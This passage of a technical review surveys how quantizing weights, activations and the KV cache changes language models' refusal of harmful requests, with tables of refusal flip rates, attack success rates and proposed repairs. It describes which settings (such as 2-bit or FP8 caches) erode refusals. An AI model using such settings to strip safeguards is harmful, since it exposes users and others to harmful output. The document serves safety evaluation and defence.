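| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, jailbreaks | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, doubled error, jailbreaks | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, prefill | +0.11 | 0.0 |

In the two builds whose compliance shifted, the projection moved as expected. Qwen2.5-3B's fell as the model became more compliant, and Llama-3.2-3B's rose slightly as it became less compliant. The other results don't fit this pattern. MXFP4 lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection almost as much without making the model more compliant. On jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit build's projection fell even further, but compliance didn't rise. Doubling Llama-3.2-3B's error produced the largest shift in compliance, but the projection moved in the opposite direction to the one expected.

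Across all the builds Kaya made, lower projections were weakly associated with more compliance. The rank correlation was −0.44 over 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, which isn't significant, and −0.54 over 14 builds of Llama-3.2-3B, which barely is. Prosvirnin and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in three 4-bit models, where compliance words moved towards harmful prompts but the models refused no less often. A change in the internal state can be too small to reverse many decisions, or other parts of the network can offset it.

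Kadadekar measured the model's uncertainty about its first token in the same AWQ and GPTQ builds. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, which describes these tests in more detail, reports that AWQ raised this uncertainty and GPTQ lowered it, though builds of both kinds lost refusals. Kadadekar also identified the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. But the excess also appeared in builds that didn't lose refusals, so it doesn't explain why only some builds did.

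The location of refusal in the activations may be more informative than its direction. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report that the loss of refusal in models with a quantized KV cache depends on whether the channels that carry refusal also have extreme values. If they do, the way the quantizer handles outliers directly affects refusal. Their evidence concerns the cache, and the weight-only studies above didn't test for this overlap.

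## Do larger models keep their refusals better, and does the model family matter?

Larger models usually lose less general ability than smaller ones when quantized to 4 bits. It is less clear that they also keep more of their refusals. Most refusal tests use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results differ as much between families as between sizes.

Larger models could keep their refusals better if more of their weights carry the same information. Each output of a layer is a sum over many weights. If *n* weights carry the same piece of information, their combined contribution grows in proportion to *n*, but independent rounding errors grow only as √n, so the relative error falls as 1/√n. The layers of Llama-3.1-70B are four times as wide as those of Llama-3.2-1B, which could halve the relative error, but only if the extra weights repeat information instead of storing more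 of it. Errors can also build up over more layers in the 70B model, which has 80, than in the 1B model, which has 16.

Long training could use up that redundancy. A developer who trains a small model on trillions of tokens is trying to fit as much as possible into each weight, and rounding does more damage to a model that depends on the exact values of its weights.

### General ability at 4 bits

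In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) quantized chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and ran them on 13 benchmarks. The table shows how many points the newer Llama models' scores changed at 4 bits. The first pair of columns averages six common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The second pair comes from IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions such as a length limit.

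| Model | Six tests: GPTQ | Six tests: AWQ | IFEval: GPTQ | IFEval: AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −10.1 | −5.7 | −16.0 | −10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.8 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.3 | −1.8 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.2 | −0.1 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | −0.1 | +0.3 | −3.3 | −28.7 |

Quantization damage falls most between 1 and 3 billion parameters. On school mathematics, the 1B model's score fell from 33.4% to 8.0% with GPTQ and to 18.0% with AWQ. The 8B model did no better than the 3B model, although their GPTQ versions were made with different programs. Quantizing the 8B model with a second program reduced its average GPTQ loss from 2.3 to 1.3 points, so small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little.

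The AWQ build of the 405B model is an exception. Its IFEval score fell from 76.2 to 47.5, below the unquantized 8B model's 50.1, while most of its other scores barely changed. GPTQ lowered the same model's IFEval score by only 3.3 points, so the problem is probably specific to the AWQ build. The drop is still relevant to refusal because models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse largely in training after pretraining, though none of the 13 test sets measures refusal itself.

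In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B lost more refusals than any others. Lee and colleagues also found that these two methods heavily damaged the model, which makes it more plausible that the lost refusals were a real effect of rounding. But Kadadekar's quality scores for those builds rose, so the two studies don't describe the same kind of damage.

### A formula for size, data and bit width

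Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, looked for a general rule by quantizing more than 1,500 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during or after training. The main series covers six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in training up to 206 billion tokens. They rounded each checkpoint with GPTQ to 4, 3 and 2 bits and measured the rise in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on 1,000 web texts. The fitted formula is

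rise in loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.497),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters outside the embedding tables and P the bit width.

Suppose developers train models of different sizes on 15 trillion tokens each. At 4 bits, the formula gives a rise of 0.40 for an 8B model. A 70B model is 8.75 times as large, and 8.75^0.226 is 1.63, so its rise is 0.40/1.63 = 0.24. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies either rise by (4/3)^5.497, or about 4.9.

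| Parameters | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.64 | 3.10 |
| 8 billion | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 70 billion | 0.24 | 1.19 |

Making a model larger helps much less than adding a bit of precision. A model would have to be about 1,100 times as large to make up for the step from 4 bits to 3. If the training data grows in proportion to model size, quantization increases the loss more in larger models. With ten times the parameters and ten times the training tokens, the increase roughly doubles.

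The exponents vary less than the absolute values. The example extrapolates to about 70 times as many tokens as the Pythia checkpoints had seen, and the constants differ between families. For Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the formula predicts that perplexity would nearly double at 3.64 bits per weight, but it rose by 22% in Kurt's Q3_K_S file, which is that size. The size exponent also varies between fits. In separate fits to 4-bit builds, Ouyang and colleagues obtained 0.384 for GPTQ, 0.399 for AWQ and 0.284 for bitsandbytes. With an exponent of 0.384, a 1B model would lose 5.1 times as much as a 70B model, compared with 2.6 times in the table.

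### More data, or a falling learning rate?

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the effect of data to how the weights settle during training. Early on, the weights change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, so the model has to tolerate variation. Later, they change only in the third or fourth decimal place, and rounding moves them much further than training does. The paper predicts that 2-bit and 3-bit versions of models trained on 100 trillion tokens will perform badly.

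Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that data is the cause and point instead to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, so later checkpoints have usually been trained on more data and at a lower rate. Anyone who fits a formula to such checkpoints can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

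SmolLM3, an open 3B model, lets researchers separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of training data, because its developers kept the rate constant for most of an 11-trillion-token run. Its 4-bit quantization error rose quickly at the start, stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the developers lowered the rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a 160-million-parameter model, lowering the rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The finished models had similar quantization errors, although the longest run used about eight times as much data as the shortest.

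That experiment is good evidence that data volume isn't the main cause, at least in small models. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since the error also rose slightly while the rate was constant. The criticism mostly doesn't affect the size exponent, because Ouyang and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same token counts. For someone choosing a model, the dispute means that two models of equal size, trained on equal amounts of data, can still differ in how well they withstand rounding.

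### Refusal losses in order of size

Few studies measure refusal in two or more sizes of one family with the same method. The table collects such comparisons at 4 bits, where negative numbers mean fewer refusals. In the rows from Agnihotri and colleagues, the figure is the change in the share of harmful requests the model didn't fulfil.

| Family | Method | Study | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
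| Llama-3.2 | AWQ | Kadadekar | 1B: −61.8; 3B: −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | GPTQ | Kadadekar | 1B: −68.2; 3B: −20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | AWQ | Kadadekar | 1.5B: −24.5; 7B: about −14 |
| Qwen2.5 | GPTQ | Kadadekar | 1.5B: −47.7; 7B: about −19 |
| Qwen3 | Plain rounding | Agnihotri and colleagues | 1.7B: −20.9; 4B: −4.3 |
| Qwen3 | AWQ | Agnihotri and colleagues | 1.7B: −3.5; 4B: +3.7 |
| Qwen3 | NF4 | Prosvirnin and colleagues | 1.7B: +2.0; 4B: +2.2; 8B: +3.5 |
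| Llama-3.2 and 3.1 | NF4 | Li and colleagues | 1B: +11; 8B: +2 |
| SmolLM2 | NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | 135M: −4.0; 360M: −9.8; 1.7B: −18.5 |

In the first six rows, the larger model keeps its refusals better. But four of those rows come from one audit, in which the software changed along with the weights, and in the fifth the smaller model's replies had become largely incoherent. The NF4 rows show no benefit from size. Qwen3 kept its refusals at all three sizes. In SmolLM2 the loss grew with size, possibly because the smallest model refused few requests before quantization and so had few refusals to lose.

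Results at lower bit widths are just as mixed. Park and colleagues found failures at 2 bits mainly in the smallest models, but Kadadekar flagged two Q2_K builds for losing refusals without losing quality, and both were 7B models. A small model that lost both refusals and quality would not have been flagged this way.

This evidence covers 11 models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. It suggests that models of around 1 billion parameters are riskier to quantize with AWQ and GPTQ, but it doesn't establish a trend that extends to 70 billion.

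### Family differences at equal size

Models of nearly the same size can behave very differently, as SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen3-1.7B did with NF4. In Kadadekar's audit, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) lost 55.5 points with GPTQ, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 20.9. These gaps are about as wide as those between models of different sizes.

Families also differ in how much rounding harms them overall. Kaya applied the same 4-bit format to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and loss on harmless replies rose by 0.144 per token in Qwen and 0.038 in Llama. Refusal shifted in both models but didn't follow the same ordering. Families differ under pruning too, though pruning sets small weights to zero, which is a different kind of damage from rounding. Li and colleagues report rapid failure in other small models, while Gemma-2-2B lost at most 2% of its refusals even with a fifth of its weights removed.

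Model families differ in many ways at once, including architecture, training text, learning-rate schedule and safety training. Some evidence suggests that the last stages of training are what matter. Xu and colleagues find in tests of the KV cache that the post-training recipe, not the architecture, determines whether refusal is concentrated in a few channels or spread over many.

SmolLM3's development shows how much training can change how well a single model withstands rounding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded the model to 3 bits after each training stage. Training on longer texts reduced the damage to general ability, a later stage aimed at reasoning greatly increased it, and supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it again. The released model is a weighted average of two checkpoints, and it withstood rounding better than either of them. Readers can't infer any of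 this from the name "SmolLM3-3B", and a later release with the same architecture could behave differently.

### Do weakly aligned models lose the most?

Prasad and Pal found the clearest loss in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe of their nine models before quantization. Weak alignment is a plausible cause, and it could also explain an apparent effect of size, because larger models in a family often refuse more before quantization. In Prosvirnin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B refused 38% of harmful requests and the 8B version refused 75%. Vega and colleagues likewise found Qwen 2 with 0.5 billion parameters 23.2% less safe on average than the 1.5B version, a larger difference than the 10.5% drop in Llama 3 with 4-bit weights.

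However, a low refusal rate doesn't by itself imply a large loss. Suppose that a model's refusal margins over a set of prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that rounding adds independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. A refusal rate of Φ(μ) then becomes Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ is the average margin. With σ = 1, the results are:

| Refusal before | Refusal after | Change in points |
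|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.0% | −4.0 |
| 90% | 81.8% | −8.2 |
| 60% | 57.1% | −2.9 |
| 40% | 42.9% | +2.9 |

The model with the lowest refusal rate refuses slightly more often, because noise pulls every rate towards 50%. Refusal rates fall furthest in models that refuse most requests but not nearly all of them.

SmolLM3-3B's loss of refusals is hard to explain by its starting refusal rate alone. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%, so if all other replies count as refusals, its refusal rate fell from 81.5% to 64.0%. Producing that drop takes noise with σ of about 2.3. The same noise would lower the refusal rate of any model that started between 81.5% and 99% by 16 to 21 points, but attack success stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. SmolLM3-3B must have had more noise, a shift towards compliance, or margins closer together than the others did. Its general sensitivity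 to rounding may be as important as its weak alignment.

Other studies also show no consistent link between how safe a model is before quantization and how much safety it loses. In Kadadekar's audit, Llama-3.2-1B started with a high refusal rate and lost the most, while Qwen3-1.7B started with a low one and lost nothing. In Chen and colleagues' study, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat was much safer than the original Gemma-7B, but its attack success rate rose more with all three methods that fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. In Kharinaev and colleagues' comparison, Mistral-7B started out less safe than Llama-3.1-8B. It lost more safety than Llama in three of the five quantized versions and less in the other two.

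Even the ranking of the original models can depend on how refusals are scored. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142* finds that the keyword rule and the judge differ by 64 to 71 points for Mistral-7B at every GGUF level. By the keyword rule, the original Mistral refused only 23.6% of prompts, so it could not have lost 60 points as Llama-3.2-1B did. AWQ lowered Mistral's refusal rate by 15.9 points and Llama's by 61.8, but the two models lost nearly the same share of their counted refusals, 67% and 66%.

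Margins may be a better basis than refusal rates for comparing models. *The Vulnerability Window* tested this on six Skywork reward models by dividing each model's margins by its noise level. The share of changed decisions then followed roughly the same curve in all six. If chat models behave the same way, size and family matter only through their effect on noise and margins, and a large model with narrow margins is not protected by its size.

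### 70B models, mixtures of experts and models released at 4 bits

The stable test scores of 70B models are the best reason to expect that they also keep their refusals after 4-bit rounding, but this evidence is indirect. Kadadekar warns against applying the audit's findings to models of 13B, 70B or more. The 405B AWQ build lost instruction following, which shows that a very large model can keep its knowledge while losing a behaviour taught later.

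Mixture-of-experts models are harder to compare by size because a small router picks only a few blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. Total size therefore overstates how many weights are used on any one token. Rounding could also change which experts the router picks, and calibration text may send few tokens to an expert that harmful requests use often. These are reasons to test such models directly, but they do not show that quantization harms refusal.

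*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports refusal for one such model, Mixtral-8x7B, but with only the cache rounded, not the weights. On 320 HarmBench prompts, Mixtral refused 37.5% originally, 38.4% with a 4-bit cache and 6.6% with a 2-bit cache. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model from the same developer, refused 35.6%, 33.4% and 18.4% in the same three settings. Mixtral's greater size gave it no advantage at 2 bits, but these results don't show how rounding the experts' weights would affect refusal.

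Models released at 4 bits, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, have no 16-bit original, so a tester can report their refusal rate but not how much quantization changed it. A safety test of the released file already covers the effect of the rounding. Converting the file to 16 bits only stores the same rounded values in a wider format, so it doesn't recover a more precise original. If someone converts the model to another format, such as a 3-bit GGUF file, a tester can measure the change in refusal rate from the 4-bit release.

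## Does quantizing activations or the KV cache cost more refusal than quantizing weights?

At 8 bits, rounding a model's activations along with its weights usually reduces refusals only slightly. At 4 bits, activations are much harder to round than weights, though the clearest evidence concerns general ability and safety knowledge, not refusal. A 4-bit KV cache changed the refusal rate by less than 4 points in ten of eleven models and eliminated most refusals in the other, Qwen-2.5-7B.

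### How a few outliers stretch the scale

Developers quantize activations mainly for speed. A weight-only build converts its weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. In a W8A8 build, the weights and activations are both 8-bit integers, which many chips can multiply directly.

Activations are hard to quantize because a few channels have values far larger than the rest. Suppose one token has the activations 0.3, −0.5, 0.8 and 60. An 8-bit grid centred on zero has 127 steps on each side, so the step size is 60/127 = 0.47 and the first three values become 0.47, −0.47 and 0.94. A 4-bit grid has only 7 steps on each side, so the step size is 8.6 and the first three values all become zero. Without the 60, the 4-bit step size would be 0.11 and the three values would become 0.34, −0.46 and 0.80.

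Outliers tend to appear in the same channels for every token, so a separate scale for each channel would solve the problem but slow the computation. Each output of a layer is a sum of products over all input channels. The chip can add these products as whole numbers and apply the scale once at the end only if all the channels share the same scale.

SmoothQuant, a common W8A8 method, avoids this by changing the numbers before rounding. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the general form of the trick as

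WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X).

Multiplying the weights by a matrix T and the activations by its inverse leaves their product unchanged. In SmoothQuant, T multiplies each channel's weights by a factor s, and T⁻¹ divides that channel's activations by s. Usually, s = √(largest activation / largest weight).

Take an outlier channel with activations up to 64 and an ordinary one with activations up to 1, both with weights up to 0.25. The factors are 16 and 2. The largest activations become 4 and 0.5, so the outlier is now 8 times the ordinary value instead of 64 times. The weights, which had equal ranges, now reach 4 and 0.5 as well. SmoothQuant has moved part of the difficulty into the weights, which are easier to round. (AWQ uses the same algebra, but to protect important weights, and leaves the activations at 16 bits.)

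Newer methods such as QuaRot use a rotation for T, which spreads an outlier over many channels. For example, a suitable rotation turns the activations (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the range.

### Eight-bit activations cost little, with one exception

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto compared five methods on the same models. GPTQ and AWQ rounded only the weights, to 4 bits. SmoothQuant, LLM.int8() and FP8 (an 8-bit floating-point format) rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits. The table shows the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and the share of safe replies to MultiJail's English prompts.

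| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | Llama-3.1-8B: safe replies | Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks | Qwen-2.5-7B: safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.7% | 83.3% | 12.7% | 87.1% |
| FP8 (W8A8) | 9.7% | 82.3% | 12.3% | 86.7% |
| LLM.int8() (W8A8) | 8.7% | 83.1% | 12.7% | 88.1% |
| SmoothQuant (W8A8) | 10.3% | 82.2% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| GPTQ (W4A16) | 11.0% | 78.7% | 15.0% | 87.0% |
| AWQ (W4A16) | 9.0% | 80.6% | 14.0% | 87.7% |

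None of the W8A8 builds did clearly worse than the weight-only builds. The largest rise in successful attacks is 2.7 points, with SmoothQuant on Qwen. That is probably about eight prompts, because the HEx-PHI figures are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 prompts in total.

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that "dynamic" methods, which set the activation scales from the user's input as the model runs, are more stable. FP8 and LLM.int8() are dynamic, while SmoothQuant fixes its scales in advance. But the two dynamic methods also used 8 bits, whereas GPTQ and AWQ used 4. SmoothQuant at 8 bits was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen, so the extra bits may explain more of the difference than the dynamic scales do.

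Gemma-7B was the exception, because nearly all its replies with SmoothQuant were invalid. The HEx-PHI scoring wrongly counted these nonsensical replies as successful attacks, which gave a 100% attack success rate. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the failure to sudden spikes in the activations of models with gated feed-forward layers. That explanation is incomplete, because Llama and Qwen have gated layers too. Rounding the activations can't be the whole cause either, since Gemma's attack success rate was 9.3% at full precision, 9.3% with FP8 and 9.7% with LLM.int8().

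### Four-bit activations damage the whole model

Methods that work well for 4-bit weights can fail when the activations are also quantized to 4 bits (W4A4). When Wee and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize Llama-3.1-8B to W4A4, its perplexity rose from 7.2 to 60.8 and its average accuracy on 11 general tests fell from 68.0% to 36.5%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a weight-only GPTQ version of the same model lost only 2.3 points on six similar tests.

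Handling the outliers first prevents most of the damage. With QuaRot's rotations, perplexity was 8.8 and accuracy was 63.0%, but accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice safety test, still fell from 62.6% to 54.8%. With GPTQ alone, it fell to 36.6%, below the 50.3% of the base model with no safety training. With either plain rounding or GPTQ, all three models in the main comparison scored between 35% and 38%, which is probably close to guessing.

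A lower SafetyBench score needn't mean fewer refusals, however. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench accuracy from 76.5% to 34.7% but raised the attack success rate on HEx-PHI by only 1.3 points. Wee and colleagues also ran AdvBench on Qwen2-7B, and found that most of the standard W4A4 methods reduced the model's safety knowledge, made it comply with more harmful requests, or both.

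Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, isolated the effect of activations by keeping the weights at full precision and rounding only the activations to 8 or 4 bits, using SmoothQuant and the related method OmniQuant. They scored replies to the 520 AdvBench requests mainly by whether the content was harmful, not by refusal phrases, and report that safety fell consistently across ten models.

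That conclusion covers seven techniques, and only two of them are quantization. The other five replace parts of the computation with polynomials or set small activations to zero. The study reports a rise in attack success from 0.19% to 69.23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but that figure describes activation approximations in general, so it doesn't show the effect of quantization. Zhang and colleagues also found that errors in the first few layers did the most harm to safety and errors in later layers did almost none. They suggest that the errors move the activations for harmful prompts into the region where those for harmless prompts normally lie.

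### Eleven models with a quantized KV cache

Rounding the cache is a narrower change, because it affects only the stored keys and values. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded the keys and values using one scale per token. Their 1,894 prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest, an instruction-following test and a set of 63 they wrote themselves.

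Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance:

flip rate = (prompts refused at 16 bits but answered with the rounded cache) / (prompts refused at 16 bits).

The table gives the refusal rate on AdvBench, with the flip rate in brackets.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 10.0% (90.3%) | 19.4% (80.6%) | 20.2% (80.2%) |
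| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% (3.7%) | 47.7% (51.6%) | 14.4% (85.5%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 96.9% | 93.5% (4.8%) | 55.8% (43.7%) | 1.9% (98.0%) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 88.5% (5.4%) | 74.6% (20.1%) | 16.9% (83.1%) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% (15.2%) | 63.5% (17.1%) | 17.7% (80.2%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 72.7% (10.6%) | 77.5% (11.4%) | 6.5% (93.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% (0.8%) | 96.3% (1.7%) | 40.6% (58.1%) |
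| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% (0.2%) | 98.3% (0.8%) | 8.1% (91.8%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 98.5% (0.0%) | 97.3% (1.2%) | 49.2% (50.0%) |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 93.8% (1.8%) | 94.4% (2.4%) | 12.9% (87.2%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% (0.2%) | 98.1% (1.2%) | 1.5% (98.4%) |

At 8 bits, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 0.6 points. At 6 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 5 of its 18 refusals of direct harmful requests in the researchers' own set, and at 5 bits it lost 15. Three other models lost many refusals at 3 bits. All eleven did at 2 bits, although larger Qwen models kept their refusals down to lower bit widths than smaller ones.

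Mistral-7B's refusal rate doesn't clearly fall until its KV cache is quantized to 2 bits, although Xu and colleagues place its failure at 4 bits. Their best-known result is that the model loses 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rises by only 3%, from 5.22 to 5.37. That 15.2% is a flip rate, which counts lost refusals but not new ones. Mistral refused 328 of the 520 requests at 16 bits and 322 with the 4-bit cache. It lost 50 refusals and gained 44, a split that chance alone would easily produce.

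### Lost refusals or a broken model?

Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal losses are too large to be churn, but its language modeling and instruction following also got much worse. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits, about 277 times the original, and to about 45,000 at 4 bits. (The paper's text mistakenly gives 1,803 as the ratio.) The share of prompts on which it followed every formatting instruction fell from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits.

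The refusal labels at 4 bits are also hard to reconcile. WildGuard, the judge, labeled Qwen as refusing only 10.0% of the harmful AdvBench requests but 97.2% of XSTest's harmless ones. A model that had merely stopped refusing wouldn't turn down nearly every harmless request. WildGuard labels each reply as refusing or complying, with no third label for gibberish, so some of these labels may be poor descriptions of what the model wrote.

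Human labels support the judge's on the harmful requests. Two people labelled 200 replies from four models without knowing which model or bit width produced each one. They were told to count gibberish as a refusal, but still found that about 90% of Qwen's refusals had become compliance at 4 bits. The sample is small, and Xu and colleagues don't report a similar check on the harmless prompts.

The 2-bit results are hard to interpret for every model. Perplexity rose at least tenfold in all of them except Mistral-Small-24B, where the increase was just under tenfold, and the models refused 48% to 99% of harmless prompts. The 3-bit results are easier to interpret. Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate fell 17 points while its perplexity rose from 5.30 to 6.66. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31.0, but it refused slightly more harmful requests, and its refusal rate on harmless ones rose from 7.6%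 to 30.4%.

Putting more text before the prompt didn't consistently make the damage worse. Xu and colleagues put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedic text before 100 of the AdvBench prompts and rounded the cache to 4 bits. Qwen's flip rate stayed between 91% and 100%, and Mistral's moved between 1.5% and 13.8% with no trend. This is evidence against cache errors gradually weakening refusal as the text grows, although it covers only two models.

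### Two kinds of FP8 in vLLM

The results above come from simulated rounding, so Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. vLLM offers two 8-bit floating-point (FP8) formats for the cache, e5m2, which has two bits for a number's significant digits, and e4m3, which has three.

On 100 AdvBench prompts, the model refused 99 with a 16-bit KV cache, 93 with e4m3 and 69 with e5m2. With e5m2 it lost 30 of the original 99 refusals, a flip rate of 30.3%, and gained none. With e4m3 it lost 7, a flip rate of 7.1%, and gained 1. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would happen about 7% of the time.

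Simulated 8-bit integer quantization flipped just 0.2% of Qwen's refusals. The difference from FP8 probably comes from how the formats space large values. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring values are 16 apart in e5m2 and 8 apart in e4m3, but only 1 apart in an evenly spaced 8-bit grid from −128 to 128. If a model depends on small differences within a channel of very large values, FP8 can lose them even though it also uses 8 bits.

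In the test reported in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, vLLM's automatic setting kept the cache at 16 bits, so an operator has to choose FP8. The paper's conference abstract, however, calls cache quantization a "production default" in vLLM and similar programs.

### Where the refusal signal lies

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to where the refusal signal lies relative to the outliers. Suppose a layer's cache has two channels and stores each value in 3 bits, which gives 8 grid points with 7 gaps between them. The outlier channel runs from −35 to 35 and the ordinary channel from 0 to 7. With one scale for the whole layer, the step is 70/7 = 10, and the grid points are −35, −25, −15, −5, 5, 15, 25 and 35. With a separate scale for each channel, the ordinary channel has a step of 7/7 = 1.

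| Channel that carries the signal | Harmful and harmless request | One scale for the layer | One scale per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0 to 7) | 4 and 1 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 1 |
| Outlier (−35 to 35) | 28 and 12 | 25 and 15 | 25 and 15 |

Separate scales restore the difference between the two requests only if the signal lies in the ordinary channel, where a shared scale erases it. The shared scale already fits the outlier channel, so separate scales change nothing if the signal lies there.

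To find out which case applies, Xu and colleagues first round one layer at a time to 3 bits and pick the layer where this flips the most refusals. They then compare the flips in that layer under the two kinds of scale:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with per-channel scales / flip rate with one shared scale).

Per-channel reduction (PCR) is the percentage of the damage in a layer that finer scales repair. It was 100% for Gemma-2-9B and 54.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

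The results of the repairs are broadly consistent with this. Giving every 64 channels their own scale cut Gemma's flip rate at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%, but cut Qwen's at 4 bits only from 90.3% to 88.2%. Rounding Qwen's first layer alone to 3 bits had flipped 68.8% of its refusals on the researchers' own prompts. Keeping its first two layers at 16 bits cut the flip rate to 1.9%, but used 7% more cache memory. Xu and colleagues report that PCR predicted which kind of repair would help in all nine main models and in OLMo-2-7B, which they hadn't used to develop the method.

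The account is less well tested than that record suggests:

- **No clear example of one case.** The method treats a PCR below 30% as the sign that refusal lies in the outlier channels, but the lowest value in the eleven models was 50%.
- **A flexible rule.** A model with a high PCR and many sensitive layers should get both 16-bit layers and finer scales. Mixtral fits that description, with 19 sensitive layers out of 32, but the recommended repair is finer scales alone.
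- **Uneven predictions.** KIVI, a cache quantizer with per-channel scales for the keys, cut the 2-bit flip rate from 58.1% to 17.6% in Llama-3.1-8B (PCR 70%) but only from 85.3% to 66.4% in DeepSeek-7B (PCR 87.5%).
- **An assumed signal strength.** Xu and colleagues say that the refusal signal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the activations as a whole. Their derivation gives that figure only if the signal is far weaker than the average direction.

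The layer tests also show an exception to Zhang and colleagues' finding that early layers matter most. The most sensitive layer was the first in Qwen-2.5-7B and the fourth in Llama-3.1-8B, but the 32nd of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B.

The keys matter more than the values. Rounding only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage in eight of the nine main models. This is likely because the model uses the keys to compute an attention score for each earlier token, then exponentiates the scores. An error of 1 in a score multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by 2.7, while an error in a value only enters an average. Some programs, including llama.cpp, let users set the precision of keys and values separately.

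### The same models with rounded weights

Five of these models also appear in the NF4 tests by Li and colleagues and, for Gemma, by Prosvirnin and colleagues. The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, from the original model as measured in the same study.

| Model | 4-bit weights (NF4) | 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2 | +1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | −1.2 |
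| Phi-3.5-mini | +2 | −3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | −89.0 |

Quantizing the weights or the KV cache removed few refusals in four of the five models. Qwen-2.5-7B kept its refusals with 4-bit weights but lost nearly all of them with a 4-bit cache, so testing a model with only its weights quantized does not show how it will behave when its cache is quantized too.

At 2 bits, the quantization method matters as much as whether it is applied to the weights or the KV cache. Plain rounding of the cache lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate by 52.5 percentage points, while quantizing it with KIVI lowered the rate by 12.7 points. Quantizing weights to 2 bits with QuIP# lowered the share of safe replies by 11.8 points in Kharinaev and colleagues' human-labelled test.

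These comparisons can't show whether the cache is more fragile than the weights in general. The studies used different prompts and judges, and Li and colleagues used only 100 prompts. NF4 also uses one scale for each block of 64 weights, while the cache tests used one scale for all the channels of a token, so the cache was quantized more coarsely at the same nominal bit width. A fair test would quantize the weights and the cache of one model with equally fine scales and give both versions the same requests.

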